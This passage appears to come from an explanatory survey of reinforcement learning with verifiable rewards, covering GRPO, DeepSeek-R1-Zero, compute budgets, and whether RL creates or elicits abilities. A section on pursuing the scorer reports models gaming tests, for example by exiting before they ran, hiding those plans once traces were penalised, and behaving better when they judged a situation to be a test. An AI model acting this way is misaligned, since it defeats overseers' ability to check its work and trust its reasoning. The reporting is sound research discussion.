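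Two further terms in GRPO restrain how much the model changes. One limits how much the training objective can gain from changing the model's probabilities on a batch of attempts. The other is a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but DeepSeek set its coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. In the formula for the RLHF optimum, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but the penalty clearly does little to keep the model close to the base model. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it. The argument that RLHF mainly reweights a predictor is therefore less useful for predicting where a long RLVR run will end.

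GRPO's main practical advantage over PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, is that it needs no second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is hard in a long trace because the model may later revise what it has written. But DeepSeek found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test. The choice between the two algorithms probably matters less than the reward and the training questions.

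In RLVR, unlike in pretraining, the model writes its own training text, which changes as the model changes. It isn't trained to match a human solution, and any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the reward. The feedback is also much sparser than in pretraining. A pass or fail on a 10,000-token trace carries at most one bit of information, whereas the next-token loss would compare the model's predictions with a text at all 10,000 positions.

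### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

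On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. These figures appear in the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first version of the preprint gave a final score of 71.0 per cent.

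The second model, R1, went through a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with more conventional post-training. The figures are percentages, except for the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
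| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chat answers) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

All three models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the large differences between them come from post-training. R1-Zero's strengths and weaknesses closely match what its reward covered. It is much better than V3 at problems with checkable answers, but much worse at following instructions and chatting, which its reward did not cover. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the mathematics scores, because the CNMO problems are newer than the base model's training data.

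R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not train it to write long ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and length jumped. So some of the improvement comes from using more computation on each answer, and the AIME scores do not separate this from better reasoning per token.

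R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek suggests that the mixture came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. If so, the model learned the habit from its data, and reinforcement learning did not remove it because the reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

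Other features of R1's traces came from fine-tuning. DeepSeek first trained R1 on several thousand traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style. R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mostly reflects its design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. This fine-tuning lowered the AIME score to 59.0 per cent, and another round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0.

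The training of R1-Zero was not free of human influence either. Its base model had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, and from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. (Whether the result counts as a new ability is a separate dispute.)

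### Written steps as working memory

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it fails on a long list of swaps in a single pass. A reasoning trace turns the long problem into many short ones. Suppose the model writes down the values of all five variables after each swap. To write the next line, it needs only the previous line and the next swap. Attention can find both, and the feed-forward network can exchange the two values. Every line takes the same few layers, so 1,000 swaps require 1,000 lines instead of a deeper network.

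Merrill and Sabharwal proved general results of this kind in "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought" (2023), which examines what problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve if it may write intermediate tokens before it answers. For an input of length n, their results are roughly as follows.

| Tokens of working | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
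| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the swaps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results assume a particular form of network and enough numerical precision. The claim that written reasoning steps add computational power also depends on unproved conjectures, such as that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

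These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Next-token training teaches a model to imitate the reasoning steps in its data, and DeepSeek observes that human solutions often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering. RLVR rewards whatever steps lead to correct answers, so it can train a model to use its own output as memory even where human texts skip the intermediate steps. An apparent limit of the architecture may therefore hold only under a particular training objective.

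The architecture still affects how much computation a task takes. A suitable recurrent layer can track 1,000 swaps while it reads them, but a transformer has to write thousands of extra tokens, each requiring another pass through the network. Those tokens also have to fit within the maximum length of text the model can handle.

### How much computation reinforcement learning takes

Reinforcement learning was a small part of the computation DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. It took about 101,000 GPU hours, while DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million on the same type of chip for DeepSeek-V3, so reinforcement learning used about 3.5 per cent of the combined total. Its share of the arithmetic was probably lower, because much of the time goes to generating attempted answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed in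 pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning accounts for 1.8 per cent of the arithmetic operations.

Developers have since used more computation for reinforcement learning, following a slowdown in the growth of pretraining. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but pretraining has grown little since, apart from another factor of ten for GPT-4.5. Lambert observes that developers now use far more computation in all stages of post-training, and increasingly in RLVR. His example of a large open run is Olmo 3.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU hours, and performance was still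 rising when it ended.

The highest share comes from a coding model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, spent more computation on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Digital Applied, a vendor, concludes that leading laboratories now generally spend more computation on post-training than on pretraining. One specialized model is too little evidence for that, and pretraining still took most of the computation for K2-Horizon, also from 2026. The published cases range from a few per cent to more than half, and they do not give a typical share for the largest commercial models.

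Reinforcement learning environments are the tasks and checkers that models practise on. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe them as central to how leading laboratories train models. They cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year.

Observers disagree about how much this spending has achieved. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to increased computation for reinforcement learning. Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* that most of the gains come from the computation models use when they answer. Lambert reports that in OpenAI's results for o1, scores rose by a roughly constant number of points with each tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning, and likewise with each tenfold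 increase in computation used to answer. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, says that data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that such training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The two causes are hard to separate because reinforcement learning can itself lead a model to write longer answers, as it did with R1-Zero.

A few studies estimate the best way to divide a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied how long small models were pretrained before reinforcement learning began. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. With small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weaker starting model. We would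 expect this from GRPO, because a weak model produces many groups in which every attempt fails.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified model of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reaches a partly different conclusion. The optimal split gives pretraining the largest share of compute, while reinforcement learning's share rises and then falls as the budget grows. Errors in the intermediate steps of the example solutions favour reinforcement learning, which makes sense because fine-tuning copies those steps while the reward checks only the result. Both studies are far from the scale of commercial models, so their percentages are less informative than the reasons behind them.

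### Rewards during pretraining

Researchers have also begun to use rewards in pretraining itself. One example is RLP, short for "Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective", by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, which *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) cites among related work. In RLP, the model writes a short passage of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is

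log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose a model gives "over" a probability of 0.5 after "The kettle boiled", and 0.8 if it first writes a thought about kettles. The thought's reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. A thought that makes "over" less likely gets a negative reward. The method doesn't require a checker, so it can use any text.

This reward still measures how well the model predicts text that somebody else wrote. It changes how the model arrives at a prediction, but not what the model is trained to predict. Training on this reward alone would therefore favor true statements over common ones no more than ordinary pretraining does.

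Another approach combines the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared training in separate stages with a unified method that can mix mid-training data into the reinforcement learning updates. On logic puzzles, the unified method had higher accuracy at small and large budgets. Separate stages were competitive at medium budgets, but only on puzzles like those in training. Puzzles are a narrow test, and the models had already completed a shared pretraining stage.

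Researchers have used rewards in pretraining, but the documented large models are still trained first to predict text. K2-Horizon's pretraining used only the next-token loss, and DeepSeek-V3's added a loss for predicting several tokens ahead.

### When the trace does not produce the answer

The reward depends only on the result, so it doesn't require the reasoning trace to explain how the model reached its answer, though people often read the trace that way. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR still produces traces that matter in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

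The first measure, causal importance, cuts the trace off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the final answer after k tokens of the trace, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. The score is the average over k of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_k and p_T, a measure of distance that is zero when they are equal. If the answer's probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of a trace and 0.9 throughout the second, the score is 0.18 (using natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the score is zero, since the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

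For the second measure, sufficiency, another model receives the trace with any statement of the answer removed. The model answers once with the question and once without it. If the two answers agree, the trace counts as sufficient. This test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 kinds, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the trace. On geometry problems, training tended to produce concrete calculations that the answer depended on, but on puzzles about rearranging matrices, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans.

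This is probably because the model didn't need the trace. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly, and on the puzzles where both measures ended low, accuracy improved about as much as it had with reasoning. Both measures increased reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This is consistent with the formal results, in which written steps help most when one pass through the network is not enough. It also suggests that traces on harder problems may be more trustworthy than these averages imply, though results from a small model on short puzzles are limited evidence for this.

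Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before RLVR raised both measures, which continued to rise during RLVR. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy. Both remedies left the architecture unchanged, and a modest change in the data or the objective determined whether the trace influenced the answer.

### Pursuing the scorer

A model can also earn a reward without doing the task. When DeepSeek trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage.

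Checkable rewards reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a test suite is also only a stand-in for working code. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned in training to pass tests without solving the coding tasks. For example, it made the program exit before the tests ran, which the scorer counted as success. Its traces often included the plan explicitly. When the researchers penalized traces that revealed such plans, the model learned to leave the plans out but often still cheated. Rewarding a trace for its content can therefore make it less informative, a possible drawback of Yu and colleagues' second remedy.

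Training can also make models more likely to recognize that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to keep OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from taking covert actions, such as withholding information from users. After this training, the models more often correctly stated in their reasoning traces that they were being evaluated. Reinforcement learning aimed only at improving ability had a similar effect, so the safety training can't be the sole cause.

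This awareness affected the models' behaviour: they took covert actions less often when a trace contained the thought that the situation was a test, and more often when it contained the thought that it wasn't. Some of the measured improvement in behaviour may therefore come from models recognising tests better. One possible cause of the awareness is that every RLVR task has a scorer, so working out what the scorer checks often raises a model's reward. Another is that training for ability makes models better at noticing details of any kind, including signs that a scenario is artificial. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

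## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far more accurate on the AIME mathematics competition. Either the model learned to solve problems its base model could not, or the base model could already solve them occasionally and training made those successes common. Average accuracy hardly distinguishes these explanations, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has almost the same average as one that never solves it.

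### Counting problems solved in many attempts

Researchers therefore let a model try each problem many times and compute pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance in one attempt is 0.1 per cent, its chance over 256 attempts is 23 per cent.

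Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. The table shows a made-up test with only two problems.

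| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts.

### Why rare successes seldom get reinforced

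Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a question 0.1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one with a probability of

1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8 per cent

On average, the model would need about 125 groups of attempts at the question to get one success to learn from. At a success rate of 0.001 per cent, it would need about 12,500.

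Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, suggest why language models might differ from the networks that learned Go without human games. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a language model needs pretraining to get any reward. But pretraining also determines which attempts the model makes, and an attempt unlike anything the base model would write is usually nonsense and gets no reward.

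However, the arithmetic covers only what a model learns directly from each question. If a training set contains 10,000 questions that the model solves 0.1 per cent of the time, about 80 groups in one pass will include a success, and what the model learns from those may help it solve the other questions. Practice on easier questions can also improve steps that the harder ones require.

### Base models catch up

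Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and image-based problems. Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the models they started from typically caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

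In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and measured how its scores changed. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

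Longer training made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve. Between steps 150 and 450, however, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on new ones, so the model was increasingly fitting a small training set. A larger and more varied set might have reduced this narrowing. The narrowing also did not appear on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, where models trained with six different algorithms solved between 96.4 and 97.4 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model's 96.2.

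Comparing individual problems gives more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the successful attempts at the hardest ones that remained. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The results for code followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a whole set of tests are much harder to guess.

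They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, like the answers the base model was most likely to write. This is weak evidence that the base model would find the same solutions, both because the test used only two problems and because an answer can have low perplexity even if it depends on a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001 each. Those ten tokens raise the perplexity by only about 7 per cent, but the base model would produce all ten only once in 10³⁰ attempts on average.

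Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, widened the range of problems the model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own output had not. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with the ordinary next-token loss solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way.

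A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had whatever produced the improvement. The contrast with other models suggests that this came from Qwen's training data. But it is unclear why random rewards improved the model at all, since they should favour right and wrong answers equally.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on changes within a batch. They argue that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, and that Qwen had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so in 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches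 the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On a benchmark of problems Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the prompt format did not suit the Qwen base model, so its measured accuracy before training was probably too low. Part of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from adjusting to the test format rather than from a new ability or better reasoning.

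*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The paper says its training problems probably did not appear in Qwen's earlier training data, but this does not rule out that the test problems did.

The best evidence that earlier data matter comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which used two saved versions of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had processed another 5 billion tokens of mid-training data. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but they ended up with different results. Since the architecture was also the same, the difference must come from how the short mid-training stage had changed the weights.

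### Studies that report new abilities

In *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that longer training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite ProRL's gains on artificially generated reasoning tasks where base models do badly. Training length alone can't explain the disagreement, because in Yue and colleagues' experiment the range of solvable problems shrank as training went on. The tasks probably matter more. Pretraining text contains a great deal of competition mathematics, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

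In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided familiar tasks by inventing four systems of symbols with their own rules. In one, a position is a direction and a number in base 7, with the letters a to g as the digits 0 to 6. "FWD (ad)" means 3 steps forward and "BACK (ef)" means 33 steps back, so together they make "BACK (ec)", or 30 steps back. They based the other three systems on the Enigma cipher machine, knitting and the Rubik's cube.

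Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that needed only one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems at least 12.5 per cent of the time, and their average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent.

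The explanation is the same multiplication that LeCun used to argue that long answers must fail, applied to steps instead of tokens. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem with a probability of

0.3^5 ≈ 0.24 per cent

If training raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, the probability of solving a five-step problem rises to 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The model can therefore learn to solve long problems by practising only the individual steps.

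Whether this ability is new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt, it would have a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would usually record the problem as one it could not solve. Yue and colleagues calculated pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. With that many, the model would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the problem would count as one it could already solve.

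The training often made Llama and Gemma models worse at operations they had already mastered, even as they improved at others. This could reduce pass@k on problems that depend on the weakened operations.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome the lack of successful attempts directly. Each of their three rounds had the following steps:

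1. The model made up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorted the problems by how many attempts they needed.
2. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems, half of them just within the model's reach and half just outside it, and the model trained on these solutions by ordinary fine-tuning.
3. GRPO continued on problems chosen so that some attempts would succeed but many problems would still be hard.

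Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved.

The teacher's solutions are new data, so these gains don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. They are consistent with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 23.3 per cent within 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 per cent for single attempts by the base version of the same model. Something in the test, such as the required format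 or maximum answer length, may have prevented the starting model from giving answers it could work out. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly more than the new method did.

### Which tokens carry the gain

Zhang and colleagues tried to trace the gain from reinforcement learning to individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised accuracy from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. They then changed how the original base model chose its tokens and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain this recovered.

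| Model and method | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 0 |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.84 | None |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35 |
| The same, using its own top choice where the models disagree | 14.74 | 51 |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice where they disagree | 18.44 | 90.5 |
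| Trained model | 19.32 | 100 |

Sharpening tests the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model's already likely answers more likely. It samples whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of the base model's probabilities. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sharpening changes them to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. On AIME, the full method did not consistently beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and the selective version in the table did not help either.

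So the trained model does more than favour the base model's most probable answers. But its abilities may not be new. Sharpening doesn't take correctness into account, so reinforcement learning could still be raising the probability of correct answers that the base model writes only occasionally. The sampling procedure also worked poorly on long answers, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. On the easier MATH-500, sharpening recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the gain across three pairs of models.

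Opening with "Alright" made the base model more accurate, which is the clearest sign of an existing ability. The word contains no information about any particular problem, so it presumably led into a style of working that the model already had. The size of the effect is less certain, because forcing "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.61 per cent, and the base model's accuracy without it varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from one run to another.

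To find out where the rest of the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models on the same text. The base model chose each token unless the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case the answer used the trained model's choice. Using the trained model's choice at these positions, about 4 per cent of the total, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain (95 per cent interval 77 to 109).

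The base model can evidently do most of the writing between those choices. But an average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is about 250 interventions, and each one affects everything that follows. The trained model also had to read the whole answer so far to decide where to intervene and what to write. Choosing a small share of the tokens can therefore require most of the skill, and the result doesn't show that the base model could have made those choices itself. When the base model used its own top choices after the same opening, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the trained model's choices.

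Simple rules could not replace these choices either. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of positions cut accuracy to 4.48 per cent. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Much of what the trained model learned was apparently when to pause, check or change course.

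With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, which supports Yue and colleagues. The combination of the two solved 67.5 per cent, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite over the base model. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced useful choices that the trained model's own pass@256 did not show, perhaps because its answers had become less varied.

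Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning also changes only a small part of a network's weights. This doesn't settle the question either, since changing a small part of a network can affect every token it produces.

### What pretraining has to supply

The studies discussed so far started from models whose pretraining data outsiders can't fully inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly which problems the models had seen. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

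The model was pretrained on problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. Afterward, it could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on one difficulty range at a time.

On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum in the base model. It did extend what the model could solve when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model had solved occasionally. This training raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, with gains both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

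Another experiment varied how often the model saw a particular story setting in pretraining, since the same arithmetic problem can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers made one setting rare or absent in pretraining, limiting it to problems with two operations, and then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. When that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

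Pretraining had to give the model some experience of the basic steps in each setting, but it did not have to include examples of the long solutions. The 1 per cent threshold applies to this small model and these problems, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

Mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped. With total computation held fixed, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training used the ordinary next-token loss, so part of the benefit that people might credit to a reward can come from training on text.

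### Three meanings of "new ability"

In the strictest sense, reinforcement learning creates an ability only if the base model would never produce a successful answer. Studies that sample a model's answers cannot establish this, because softmax gives every possible text some probability and a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. After n failures in a row, the rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1.2 per cent for 256 attempts and 0.3 per cent for 1,024. By the strict standard, even a network with random weights can write a correct proof, since it would eventually produce one.

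For most practical purposes, an ability is new if the base model succeeded too rarely to be useful. How rare is too rare depends on the budget and on whether someone can recognize a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 256 times and keep the program that passes, but a patient who asks a medical question 256 times gets many different answers and can't tell which is right. For that patient, raising the success rate from 1 to 90 per cent creates a new ability, although pass@256 would barely change.

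Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine steps it already knows. Wang and colleagues' models could already carry out single operations some of the time, and after training they reliably combined several. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that correct solutions to longer problems often had a different structure from the solutions their models had seen in the more common setting. Calling this "bringing out" an ability understates the change, because someone can know every rule of algebra and still be unable to prove a theorem. But the models had to learn the steps in earlier training.

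There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities in the practical sense, and the controlled experiments also show new combinations. For competition mathematics, where pretraining supplies many worked solutions, Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes models produce solutions more often that they could already produce.

### From small models to frontier runs

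The largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The longest run by Yue and colleagues in the table above had 450 steps, and the runs by Wang and colleagues had 100. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs could eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

Large runs may achieve more, for two reasons. A stronger base model solves harder problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely. A long run can also move on to harder problems as the model improves. The model may go from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to solving it once in 100, at which point reinforcement learning can work on it directly. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend selecting training problems this way.

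Long tasks should also show a bigger difference. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the base model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It completes the task in 0.004 per cent of attempts, and has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99.9 per cent, a single attempt succeeds 37 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and models can correct mistakes. But they suggest that results on problems with short solutions may underestimate what reinforcement learning adds to long programming or research tasks.

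However, a larger reinforcement learning run can also lose more variety, and a larger pretraining corpus contains more solutions that reinforcement learning could merely bring out. High scores from commercial models don't show whether reinforcement learning created an ability or brought out an existing one, because companies seldom release the base models and outsiders can't give them hundreds of attempts at each task. A convincing test would compare a large model before and after reinforcement learning on problems written after its pretraining data was collected. It would allow enough attempts to detect rare successes and would check the reasoning as well as the answers.
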